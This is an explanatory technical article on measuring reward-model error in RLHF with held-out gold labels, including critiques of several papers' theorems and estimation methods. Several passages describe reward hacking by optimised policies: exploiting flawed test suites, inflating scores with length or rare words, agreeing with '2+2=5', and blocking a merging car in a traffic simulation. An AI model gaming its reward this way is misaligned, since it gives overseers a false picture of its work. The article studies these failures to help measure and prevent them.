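# Held-out gold labels as a stand-in for true human values when measuring reward-model error

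## Reward models, gold labels and the substitution between them

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number estimating how good the response is. Chatbot developers train reward models on human judgments, then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT. Developers turned to it because nobody has managed to write a formula for a helpful or honest answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

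A reward model's scores contain errors, and training on the scores can make the errors worse, so researchers want to measure how far the scores are from what people actually value. They can't measure the true value of a response directly, so they collect a separate set of careful judgments, called gold labels, keep it out of training and treat it as the truth. But gold labels also come from people or machines. Often they come from people much like those whose judgments trained the reward model, and then both sets of judgments can be wrong about the same responses.

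### How comparisons become scores

A reward model is trained on comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The worse response may come from the language model being trained, an earlier version of it, or an adversarial generator. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that this choice determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

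To get from choices to numbers, developers most often use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength and that the stronger of two responses usually, though not always, wins. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

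where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two points 88 per cent.

The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs the score. For each recorded comparison, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). When the chosen response leads by two points, the loss is 0.13; when it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. The parameters therefore change most where the scores disagree with the annotator's choice. This method is old for the field but still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training general-purpose reasoning models, describes a reward model built this way from a 72-billion-parameter language model and calls its score a "proxy metric" for quality.

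The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 7 has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Giving each response a single score also forces all responses into one ranking. If a group of people prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can reproduce the cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from this limitation.

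The fit is far from perfect even where the assumptions roughly hold. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, report that reward models' agreement with held-out comparisons often peaks at 60 to 75 per cent. Some of the shortfall presumably comes from disagreement among annotators, which no scoring rule could predict.

### Optimising against the score

The policy, π, is the model that produces the responses. Formally, it is a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Training raises a score called the proxy reward, r, but developers want to raise the true utility, U, which is how good a response is by the values the system ought to serve.

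In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from the sensible language model it started as, so developers subtract a penalty for distance. They maximise

average r − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π/π₀), the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become. Its unit is the nat. At zero the two policies are identical; at two nats a typical response is about seven times as probable as it was under the starting policy. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his book, describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind and a part of most RLHF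 implementations.

The optimisation pressure, β, is how strongly the policy is pushed towards high proxy reward. It equals 1/λ in the formula above, so a lighter penalty means more pressure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses β for the weight of the penalty, so a higher β there means less pressure.

Developers can also apply optimization pressure without further training by using best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the resulting KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for four draws and 5.9 for a thousand. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 draws to reach about 10 nats.

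This danger is an example of Goodhart's law, from economics, which Gao and colleagues word as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." With reward models, U usually rises and then falls as optimisation pressure increases. Selecting for high r mostly selects good responses at first, so U rises too. As the pressure grows, probability shifts onto responses unlike any that the annotators compared, where the reward model is extrapolating, and r keeps rising while U falls. Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy past that turning point. Lambert gives two examples: long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than shorter ones, and repeated rare words that raise the score because of a quirk in the reward model's training.

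### Putting G in the place of U

A researcher needs r − U to locate the turning point or to know how large the error is at any moment. But no dataset contains U, which Wang and colleagues define as what developers actually want and describe as unobserved. Training instead uses a substitute built from human annotations, labels by other AI systems, or automatic checkers.

Researchers build the best reference they can, for example by recruiting more careful judges, collecting several opinions on each response, or writing more thorough tests. They keep the results, called gold labels (G), out of training. In programming tasks, G is often a second suite of tests. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a study of how language models come to exploit flawed rewards, optimises a model against one suite and measures the intended objective with a "gold" suite that is unavailable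 during training. A solution counts as a hack if it scores high on the training suite and low on the gold suite. A program with a bug that neither suite checks for would pass both and count as correct.

Researchers then average r − G over the policy's responses and report the result as the distance between the reward and human values. The first version of *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) does this. In its theory, the paper calls U unknown and only approximated, and defines the "Alignment Gap" as the average of r − U. In its experiments, it reports the same gap as "measured against held-out high-quality U labels". Since U is unknown, those labels can only be somebody's estimates of it, so Gaikwad measured r − G.

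Theorists can make the same substitution without collecting any labels. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) assumes that human preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with some hidden reward function, and takes that function as "the ground-truth reward function". This is a legitimate assumption for a theorem. If it were applied to real annotators, whatever produced their choices, including a weakness for flattery, would count as ground truth by definition.

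What the substitution costs follows from one line of algebra. For any response,

r − U = (r − G) + (G − U).

Averaged over the policy's responses, the left side is the true gap and r − G is the measured gap. The remainder, G − U, is the reference error, the error of the gold labels themselves. The measured gap equals the true gap only when the reference error averages zero over the responses that the policy gives. (The subtraction also needs r and G on a common scale, which Bradley–Terry scores do not come with. Gao and colleagues shift each of their reward models so that the starting policy averages zero.)

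For a policy that is changing under optimisation, that requirement amounts to three conditions. The first is that the gold labels are right on average. Individual errors cancel out if they are too high as often as they are too low, but a bias shared by all the gold judges, such as a preference for longer answers, does not.

The gold labels also have to cover the responses the policy gives now. Judgments of the starting policy's answers don't cover the answers that appear after heavy optimisation, where r is least reliable. When G is itself a model or a test suite, it will output a verdict on any response, which hides the gap in coverage, so somebody still has to check that the verdicts on the new responses are accurate.

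Finally, the errors of G must not rise and fall with r. This condition is the easiest to miss, because a gold set can pass every check of its average before optimisation and fail afterwards. Suppose a starting policy gives plain and polished answers equally often, and both kinds are really worth 5. The reward model gives polished answers 7 and plain ones 3. The gold judges also like polish, though less, and give 6 and 4. Over the starting policy's responses, r, G and U all average 5, so both gaps are zero and the gold labels appear accurate.

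Once the policy has been optimised to give only polished answers, the average of r is 7, of G 6, and of U still 5. The measured gap is therefore 1, while the true gap is 2. The measurement misses half of the reward model's error, called the shared error, because the gold judges make it too. If the judges had instead disliked polish, giving 4 to polished answers and 6 to plain ones, the measured gap would have been 3, which is too high. If they had marked every answer one point too high, the measured gap would have been one point too low at every stage, but its growth under optimisation would have been correct. How much G's errors distort the measurement therefore depends less on their size than on whether they correlate with r.

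### Held out and independent

The usual defence of gold labels is that they were held out, meaning that nobody used them to fit the reward model. To be independent as well, they must come from a process that makes different errors from the one that produced the training labels, and held-out labels can easily fail this stronger test.

Suppose a pupil sits two exam papers, both marked by a teacher who favours long answers. The pupil sees from the marks on the first paper that longer answers score higher, and writes at length on the second. The second paper is held out in the statistical sense, because its questions are new and the pupil didn't use its marks to revise. Even so, the higher mark on it reflects the teacher's preference for length as much as any gain in knowledge. A second teacher's marking might expose this, unless she trained at the same college and picked up the same preference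 there.

Machine learning researchers use held-out data to guard against overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Lambert distinguishes this from overoptimisation. In overfitting, the training and held-out scores measure the same task on different examples. In overoptimisation, the model does improve at what the proxy measures, but the proxy measures the wrong thing. Fresh examples from the same annotators expose memorisation but do little against a wrong measure, since the annotators bring the same preferences to them. The 60 to 75 per cent agreement that Lambert and Calandra cite has the same limit, because it measures how well r predicts the choices of a certain group of annotators. They write that the assumed link between higher reward scores and better downstream results "is not proven".

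A 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, which Lambert recounts, shows that a held-out set can reveal some reward-model errors even when it is not independent of the training data. They split one preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one model while using the other as a test. The two scores rose together at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the test reward model. The split exposed errors peculiar to one half of the data. A preference present throughout the dataset would have affected both reward models and raised both scores, so it would have looked like progress.

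## How the gap is defined

In symbols, Gaikwad's "Alignment Gap" for a policy π is

Δ(π) = E[r(x, y) − U(x, y)],

where E stands for an average, x is a prompt and y is the policy's response to it. A positive gap means that the proxy reward overrates the policy's responses on average. Wang and colleagues subtract in the other direction, so a positive value in their survey means that r is too low.

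The gap, Δ, depends on the policy as well as the reward model, as the example of the polished answers showed. The most important question is therefore how Δ changes as the optimisation pressure, β, increases.

### How optimisation changes the gap

An optimiser that solved the KL-penalised objective perfectly would arrive at the policy

π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. This policy starts from the probabilities in π₀ and tilts them towards high scores. At β = 2, for example, a response that scores one point more than another gains on it by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.

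Let f be any number attached to a response, such as its score or its true utility. For a single prompt, the average of f under the tilted policy is

E_β[f] = E₀[f · exp(βr)] / E₀[exp(βr)],

where E₀ averages over the starting policy's responses. Differentiating with respect to β brings down a factor of r in both the numerator and the denominator, and the quotient rule gives

dE_β[f]/dβ = E_β[f · r] − E_β[f] · E_β[r] = Cov(f, r).

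The covariance is positive when responses with above-average scores tend to have above-average f as well. Putting r − U and then U in the place of f gives two rates:

dΔ/dβ = Cov(r − U, r) = Var(r) − Cov(U, r)

dE[U]/dβ = Cov(U, r).

With many prompts, each rate is the average of the covariances within each prompt. If gold labels replace U, the formulas also include the covariance between r and the reference error.

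The gap can widen even while the responses are getting better. Suppose that an extra point of the score r comes, on average, with s extra points of quality U, where s is Cov(U, r) divided by Var(r). As r rises, the gap grows whenever s is below 1, but U falls only when s is below 0. When s is between 0 and 1, U rises more slowly than r.

The clearest case is r = 2U. This proxy ranks every response correctly, and optimising it leads to the same policies as optimising U with twice the pressure. Since r − U equals U, the gap grows exactly as fast as the responses improve. This harmless proxy therefore meets Gaikwad's condition for reward hacking, which is a positive covariance between r − U and r at the starting policy.

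A proxy with real errors can work almost as well. Let r = U + e, where e is noise that is independent of U among the starting policy's responses to a prompt. Tilting by exp(βr) is the same as tilting by exp(βU) and exp(βe) separately, so U and e stay independent. As β increases, the gap grows at the rate Var(e), because optimisation favours responses with high e, but average U also grows, at the rate Var(U). At any given β, average U is the same as it would be without the noise. The noise only increases the KL divergence needed to reach it, because the policy also shifts toward responses with high e. If U and e are both normally distributed with variance 1, a policy optimised on r gains 1.4 points of U at a KL divergence of 2 nats, compared with 2 points for a policy optimised on U itself.

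U falls only when high scores go with low utility. This can begin partway through training, because the covariance between score and utility depends on the current policy. For example, a prompt might have four possible responses. Three have utilities of 2, 4 and 6, and the reward model scores them correctly. The starting policy gives each of these three 33 per cent of the time. The fourth has a utility of 3 but a score of 7, and the starting policy gives it 1 per cent of the time.

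At the start, U averages 3.99 and Cov(U, r) is 2.6, so optimisation raises U. U peaks at about 5.6 when β is near 1.3, where the covariance crosses zero. By β = 5, U has dropped to 3.5, below its starting value. The gap grows throughout, from 0.04 at the start to 0.37 at the peak and 3.3 at β = 5, so no one could have located the turning point from its growth.

Gaikwad's own measurements have this problem. He estimated the gap at five levels of pressure for each of five training methods and found that it rose in all of them, at rates from 0.03 per unit of β for supervised fine-tuning to 0.09 for RLHF. By the identity, those slopes show only that the held-out labels did not keep up with the proxy. They are also hard to compare across methods, because β was the KL coefficient in RLHF, the number of gradient steps in fine-tuning and a temperature in other methods. Gaikwad's results on adversarial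 prompts such as "2+2=5" are more informative. Heavily optimised models agreed with the error more than 80 per cent of the time, and he reports that U itself dropped.

The identity is exact for the tilted policy, but real training only approximates that policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, estimated the highest reward gain possible at each KL divergence and compared three methods with it. On a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model, the limit was 2.76 points. Best-of-n reached 2.72, while the best runs of two common reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO, reached 2.12 and 2.08. On a summarisation task with a smaller model, the limit was 0.39, and GRPO and PPO reached 0.28 and 0.21. A gap curve from a GRPO or PPO run therefore reflects the optimiser's shortcomings as well as the optimisation pressure.

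### The scale of the proxy reward

Bradley–Terry scores do not share a zero point or a unit with U. Adding a constant c(x) to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the tilted policy, because the constant cancels out of both. Two reward models that differ only by such constants therefore lead to the same policy, but their gaps differ by the average of c(x). In the four-response example, the policy under very heavy optimisation always gives the fourth response, and the gap is 7 − 3 = 4. Subtracting 10 from every score changes the gap to −6 without changing the policy.

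Gao and colleagues recentre the scores on the starting policy, which removes the offset, so the change in the gap since the start has a definite value once a unit is chosen. The Bradley–Terry formula ties a point of r to how often judges pick the better response, but true utility has no such natural unit, so anyone subtracting it has to decide how much utility a point of r is worth.

The scale of the reward model's scores can reverse the trend in the gap, r − U. If r = 2U, the gap is U, which grows as optimisation improves the responses. Dividing the scores by four gives r = U/2, which ranks responses identically and produces the same policies under four times the optimisation pressure. But the gap is now −U/2, so it falls as the responses improve.

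One remedy is to rescale r and U so that both have the same variance among the starting policy's responses to a prompt. Then s begins as the correlation between them, which is at most 1, so the gap grows at first for every proxy that is not perfectly correlated with U. The initial direction of the gap no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, but it is almost uninformative because it is the same for all imperfect proxies.

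Offsets between groups of responses to the same prompt do more harm. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a dataset in which annotators compare helpful answers with other helpful answers, and refusals with other refusals, but never a helpful answer with a refusal. A reward model trained on this dataset can add M points to every helpful answer and subtract M from every refusal without changing its training loss. This offset doesn't cancel out of the policy, and at M = 1 and β = 2 it multiplies the odds of a helpful answer over a refusal by exp(4), or about 55. Similar splits can arise between step-by-step and direct answers, or between responses that use a search tool and those that don't.

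Under the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, how often judges choose response A over response B determines the difference between the two responses' scores. A chain of comparisons determines the difference for responses that nobody compared directly, so it is undetermined only when no chain connects them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that Bradley–Terry training captures which response people prefer but not by how much.

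### What Gaikwad's theorems establish

The main bound in Gaikwad's first version builds on the covariance identity. Simplified, it is

Δ(π_β) ≥ Δ(π₀) + aβ − cβ² − (a term for label noise),

where a is positive if r − U and r have a positive covariance at the start, and the noise term shrinks as the number of judgments grows. The cβ² allows for what a straight line misses, and the bound applies only up to some limited pressure β₀. Within that range the reasoning is sound. It also shows why more labels of the same kind don't help with misspecification: they shrink the noise term and leave a alone.

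In one of Gaikwad's theorems, Δ goes to infinity if Cov(r − U, r) stays above some fixed positive number as β grows. But he assumes that r and U lie between 0 and 1, so Δ can never exceed 1. The theorem avoids contradiction only because its condition can never be met. Each unit of β would have to add at least a fixed amount to Δ, which is bounded, so the covariance has to shrink. For example, with two equally likely responses that score 1 and 0, the variance of r is 0.25 at β = 0, 0.007 at β = 5 and 0.00005 at β = 10. In his closing catalogue of "laws", Gaikwad drops the condition and claims an infinite gap for every r that differs from U, which is false for bounded scores.

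His "trilemma" has the same weakness. According to it, no method that learns from finite, noisy feedback can guarantee unlimited optimisation pressure, a gap of zero and a small gap in new settings all at once. To prove this, he puts an arbitrarily large β into the bound above and claims that the linear term dominates, but at large β the negative squared term does. If a and c are both 0.1, the guaranteed growth in the gap peaks at 0.025 when β = 0.5, and the bound guarantees none beyond β = 1.

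A second proof, in the appendix, omits the squared term and applies the result outside its range. Its conclusion that the gap in new settings is unbounded rests on a lower bound that goes to minus infinity, but such a bound is consistent with a gap of any size. Gaikwad makes a similar mistake when he reads the main bound as showing that a change of setting makes the gap worse. The term for the change is subtracted, so it only weakens the guarantee.

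The trilemma is also false as stated, since it requires only that r differ from U. Suppose that U averages 1/2 over the starting responses to every prompt and that r = U/2 + 1/4. This proxy gives nearly every response the wrong score, but its gap starts at zero and falls as U improves, whatever the mix of prompts. Label noise doesn't change this as long as optimisation still raises U. The example works because the gap is signed, so a score that is too low counts as better than a correct one.

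The identity still holds, and the gap still grows under light pressure when the covariance is positive. Under heavy pressure, the policy settles on the highest-scoring responses that the starting policy can produce, and the gap approaches a finite limit, the average of r − U on those responses. With scores between 0 and 1, this limit can be harmless, or it can come close to 1 if the highest-scoring responses are worthless. For a heavily optimised policy, the reward model's errors on its highest-scoring responses matter far more than its errors on typical ones.

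### The utility lost by training on the proxy

A developer may care less about how wrong the scores are than about how much utility is lost as a result. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate this loss by comparing two tilted policies with the same KL penalty λ, one optimised on the proxy and the other on a "gold reward". They define the gold reward as a perfect measure of the user's preferences, so it corresponds to U rather than to any set of labels a researcher could collect.

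Their starting point is a version of the covariance identity that covers the whole distance from π₀ in one step. Let w_r = exp(r/λ) / E₀[exp(r/λ)], which is the factor by which optimisation multiplies a response's probability. The total gain in U from training on r is then Cov₀(U, w_r), where Cov₀ is the covariance over the starting policy's responses. Training on U itself would gain Cov₀(U, w_U), with w_U defined in the same way. The loss from using the proxy is the difference:

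L = Cov₀(U, w_U − w_r).

Since every term refers to the starting policy, a researcher with scores for its responses can estimate the gain before any training. In the experiments, estimates of the gain in r usually settled with fewer than a thousand responses per prompt, though they settled more slowly when λ was small.

In the four-response example, L is 0.18 at λ = 1 and 2.45 at λ = 0.2. Adding a constant to r doesn't affect L, because the constant cancels inside w_r, but rescaling r does. With r = 2U and λ = 1, L is −0.26. The proxy-trained policy does better than the one trained on U in this case only because doubling the reward doubles the optimization pressure.

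Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss L is at most a constant times the standard deviation of U times the root-mean-square of r − U, both taken over the starting responses. The constant grows as λ falls. They summarise this result as a loss that grows with the reward error and as λ falls, but the loss may stay well below the bound. When r is U plus independent noise, L is zero at every λ, however large the noise. When r = 2U, L approaches zero as λ falls, because both policies converge on the best response.

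The ceiling also quickly becomes too high to be useful as λ falls. For scores between −1 and 1, the constant can reach exp(2/λ)/λ, which is 109 at λ = 0.5 and nearly five billion at λ = 0.1, although two policies can differ by at most 2 points of U. Root-mean-square error also ranks proxies badly. It is 0.4 for the four-response proxy, which loses 2.45 points at λ = 0.2, but 4.3 for r = 2U, which loses none.

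The paper also includes a theorem that averaging n reward models shrinks the loss in proportion to 1/√n if the models are independent and right on average. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the models make, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work.

### Other ways to measure the difference

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, averages the absolute difference |r − U| over what the policy does, so that overrating one response can't cancel out underrating another. The reward model that favored polish had a gap of zero over the starting responses but an average absolute difference of 2. Like the gap, this measure requires r and U to be on a common scale.

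Regret is the utility of the best possible policy minus the utility of the actual one. Calculating it doesn't involve subtracting U from r, so only U needs a unit. Gaikwad also uses regret, in a separate theorem about how many judgments a learner needs, and calls it a "gap" there too.

Other definitions rely on order alone. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. Skalse and colleagues (2022), whom they cite, apply the idea to whole policies and treat a proxy as open to hacking if some change of policy raises the average of r and lowers the average of U. A proxy can fail this test even when it ranks every response correctly. Suppose three responses have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and scores of 0, 1 and 10. A policy that always gives the middle response averages 1 on both r and U. Switching to a policy that gives the best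 response 49 per cent of the time and the worst 51 per cent raises the average of r to 4.9 and lowers the average of U to 0.98.

Laidlaw and colleagues require only that r and U correlate over the starting policy's behaviour. They call it reward hacking when optimising such a proxy lowers U below its starting value. Correlation has no unit, but computing it across prompts requires first removing each prompt's arbitrary constant.

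Optimizing a proxy can lower the true reward even when the two are positively correlated. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments where they knew the true reward. Five of the proxies led to policies with low true reward. They measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a policy from early in training, and again for the policy with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the second policy but still strongly positive in most cases, including some where the true reward had fallen.

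The only environment with a negative correlation was a traffic simulation in which the proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Larger models learned to stop a car from merging onto the highway, which kept the rest of the traffic moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck.

Accuracy on held-out pairs, the share of comparisons in which r agrees with the judge, needs no common scale either. The table below applies all six measures to the four-response prompt. The "exploitable" proxy is the one that gives the fourth response a score of 7, the "stretched" proxy is 2U, and the "shifted" proxy is U − 5. The gap, the absolute difference and regret are computed for a policy under such heavy pressure that it always gives the top-scoring response. Correlation and accuracy are computed on the starting policy's responses, with U as the judge.

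| Measure | Stretched | Shifted | Exploitable | Common scale for r and U? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of r − U | 6 | −5 | 4 | Yes |
| Average absolute difference | 6 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Regret | 0 | 0 | 3 | No, only a unit for U |
| Reversal of preference order | No | No | Yes | No |
| Correlation under the starting policy | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | No |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 100% | 100% | 98% | No |

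Only the exploitable proxy leads to any loss of utility, yet it has the smallest absolute difference of the three and a smaller gap than the stretched proxy. It ranks last on correlation and accuracy, but the response that causes the failure makes up only 1 per cent of the starting policy's output, so the margins are small and a developer would probably still accept the proxy. Regret shows both the failure and its size, but computing it requires the true utility of the optimised policy's responses and of the best responses it could have given.

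## Estimating the gap from held-out labels

Researchers cannot measure regret, but they can estimate the measured gap, the average of r − G, for any policy they can sample from. The procedure is short:

1. Draw prompts at random from those the policy will face in use.
2. Sample one response to each prompt from the optimised policy.
3. Have the gold judges label these responses without seeing the reward model's scores.
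4. Put r and G on one scale.
5. Subtract G from r for each response and average the differences.
6. Report the average with a confidence interval.

One way to get a common scale is to compare each response with a reference response to the same prompt, drawn from the starting policy. If the new response scores d points higher than the reference under r, the reward model predicts that a judge will prefer it with probability σ(d). The gold label is 1 if the gold judge prefers it and 0 if not. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and any constant that the reward model adds to all responses to a prompt cancels out. If the reward model predicts that the new responses win 90 per cent of the time and the gold judges prefer them 80 per cent of the time, the measured gap is 0.10. But the scale flattens at the top. Leads of five and ten points both give probabilities above 0.99, so further growth in r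 barely changes the measured gap.

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 · s/√n on each side of the average, where s is the standard deviation of r − G and n is the number of labels. A half-width of h therefore needs

n = (1.96 · s/h)².

With s = 0.3 and h = 0.01, that is about 3,460 labels. The standard deviation s would be 0.3 if the gold judges preferred the new response nine times in ten and the reward model always predicted 0.9. If they preferred it half the time and the reward model always predicted 0.5, s would be 0.5 and the same precision would take 9,604 labels. A half-width of 0.05, enough for a rough check, takes about 140 labels at s = 0.3.

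The formula assumes that the differences are independent, which is why the procedure takes one response per prompt. With four responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between their differences, 3,460 labels give only about as much precision as 1,380 independent ones. A researcher who uses several responses per prompt can resample whole prompts when computing the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, similarly resamples 82 papers instead of the thousands of pairs of review items drawn from them.

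### Why an old labelled set is not enough

Fresh labels are the main expense, but labels on the starting policy's responses can in principle be reused. Each old response gets the weight w = π(y | x)/π₀(y | x), the factor by which optimisation changed its probability. The weighted average of r − G then has the same expected value as a plain average over the new policy's responses. As optimisation proceeds, however, a few responses soon carry nearly all the weight. With N old labels, the effective sample size is N/E₀[w²], which is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision.

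For best-of-n sampling the weights have a simple form. Let u be the share of the starting policy's responses to a prompt that a given response beats on proxy reward. Under the starting policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density n · uⁿ⁻¹, and since the starting density is 1, this is also the weight. Then

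E₀[w²] = ∫₀¹ n² u²ⁿ⁻² du = n²/(2n − 1),

and the effective sample size is N(2n − 1)/n². For best-of-4, 10,000 old labels are worth 4,375 fresh ones. For best-of-1000 they are worth 20, because only about ten of the 10,000 responses fall in the top thousandth, where the new policy's responses mostly lie. With s = 0.3, twenty labels give a half-width of 0.13. Matching 3,460 fresh labels would take 1.7 million old ones.

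The effective sample size can be even smaller for the KL-penalised policy. If proxy scores are normally distributed, it is N · exp(−2 · KL), so 10,000 labels give an effective sample size of 183 at 2 nats and less than 0.1 at 5.9 nats, the divergence of best-of-1000. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by at most n, but exponential tilting has no such limit. Weighting also can't help with a kind of response that the starting policy never gave, because it has no labels.

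### Accuracy on fixed pairs

Most evaluations of reward models report unweighted accuracy on a fixed benchmark of previously labelled pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to the training prompts and the current policy's outputs, so accuracy measured on other responses may mislead. Empirical results on how much it misleads are mixed.

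Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a simulation in which a reward model stood in for the human. They trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset with different shares of the labels flipped at random, then used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. For each of the 90 gold-proxy pairs, they measured the proxy's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark and how much of the possible gain in gold score a policy achieved by optimising the proxy. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, and proxies of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. Random label flips are also a mild kind of error, because they introduce no systematic difference between the proxy and the gold standard except by chance.

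One of their results seems to count against the case for fresh responses. When they built the test pairs from the outputs of Llama-3-8B, the model they were optimising, the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose only to 0.65 for PPO. But they used one set of these pairs for all the proxies, so the responses presumably came from the model before optimisation. Their other finding fits the coverage argument better. For PPO, the most predictive test pairs were those whose preferred response ranked near the top on gold score, which is where they say PPO pushes the policy.

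*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top reward models' RewardBench scores and the performance of policies trained on them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, and four responses to choose from instead of two. The paper reports that scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results but provide only "a helpful signal" for PPO. A reward model from a different language model family than the policy could score well on the benchmark and still train a much worse policy.

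In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report the weakest correlations. Their benchmark tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. They used six reward models to optimise a small policy and had a larger language model grade the results against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the grade was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Under both methods, the least accurate reward model, at 54 per cent on average, produced the second-best policy, and a larger model from the same family, at 66 per cent, produced the worst. Under PPO, that worst policy scored well below the untrained one.

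Ma and colleagues nevertheless call benchmark accuracy "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. Their benchmark did beat two earlier ones, but with only six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. They support their claim with confidence intervals for each model's accuracy over hundreds of prompts, but these don't establish whether there would be any correlation in another six reward models.

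Part of the problem is that accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, although some mistakes hardly affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights mistakes by how much they harm the optimisation. The weighted scores usually predict the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy, but the correlation "can still be weak". Benchmark accuracy can help a developer discard bad reward models, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the gap for the final policy.

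### Joining a few gold labels to many cheap judgments

If thousands of fresh gold labels cost too much, a researcher can collect a few hundred and have a cheaper judge, usually another language model, label the rest. The reward model can score any number of responses, so the average of r requires no labels and only the average of G remains to be estimated.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most existing pipelines either treat the language model's verdicts as ground truth or patch them with rules of thumb. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, uses the gold labels to correct the cheap judge's average instead:

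estimate = (average of C over all responses) + (average of G − C over the gold-labelled ones),

where C is the cheap judgment. Suppose a language-model judge compares 50,000 of the policy's responses with their references and prefers the policy's response 70 per cent of the time. Gold judges label a random 500 of them. On those 500, the cheap judge prefers 355 of the policy's responses and the gold judges prefer 310. They disagree on 65: in 55 cases only the cheap judge prefers the policy's response, and in 10 cases only the gold judges do. The correction is (310 − 355)/500 = −0.09, so the estimated average of G is 0.61. If the reward model predicts an average of 0.80, the measured gap is 0.19.

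If the gold-labelled responses are a random sample of the policy's responses, the interval is valid however bad the cheap judge is, though a worse judge makes it wider. *PPI++* (2023) adds a factor λ that scales down the cheap judge's contribution when its verdicts predict G poorly. Setting λ = 0 uses the gold labels alone, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The six-step procedure is a case of prediction-powered inference with the reward model as the cheap judge, because the average of r over all responses cancels, leaving the average of r − G over the labelled ones.

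The Rogan–Gladen formula, from a 1978 paper, is an older correction for the same problem. It starts from two error rates. Sensitivity, q₁, is how often the cheap judge says yes when the gold label is yes, here 300/310 = 0.968. Specificity, q₀, is how often it says no when the gold label is no, here 135/190 = 0.711. If θ is the true share of gold yeses, then, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the cheap judge says yes at the rate

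p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With p = 0.70, θ comes to 0.605. The table compares the methods on this example.

| Method | Estimated average of G | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge alone, 50,000 responses | 0.700 | 0.004 |
| Gold labels alone, 500 responses | 0.620 | 0.043 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.610 | 0.031 |
| The same with λ = 0.77 | 0.612 | 0.029 |
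| Rogan–Gladen | 0.605 | 0.042 |

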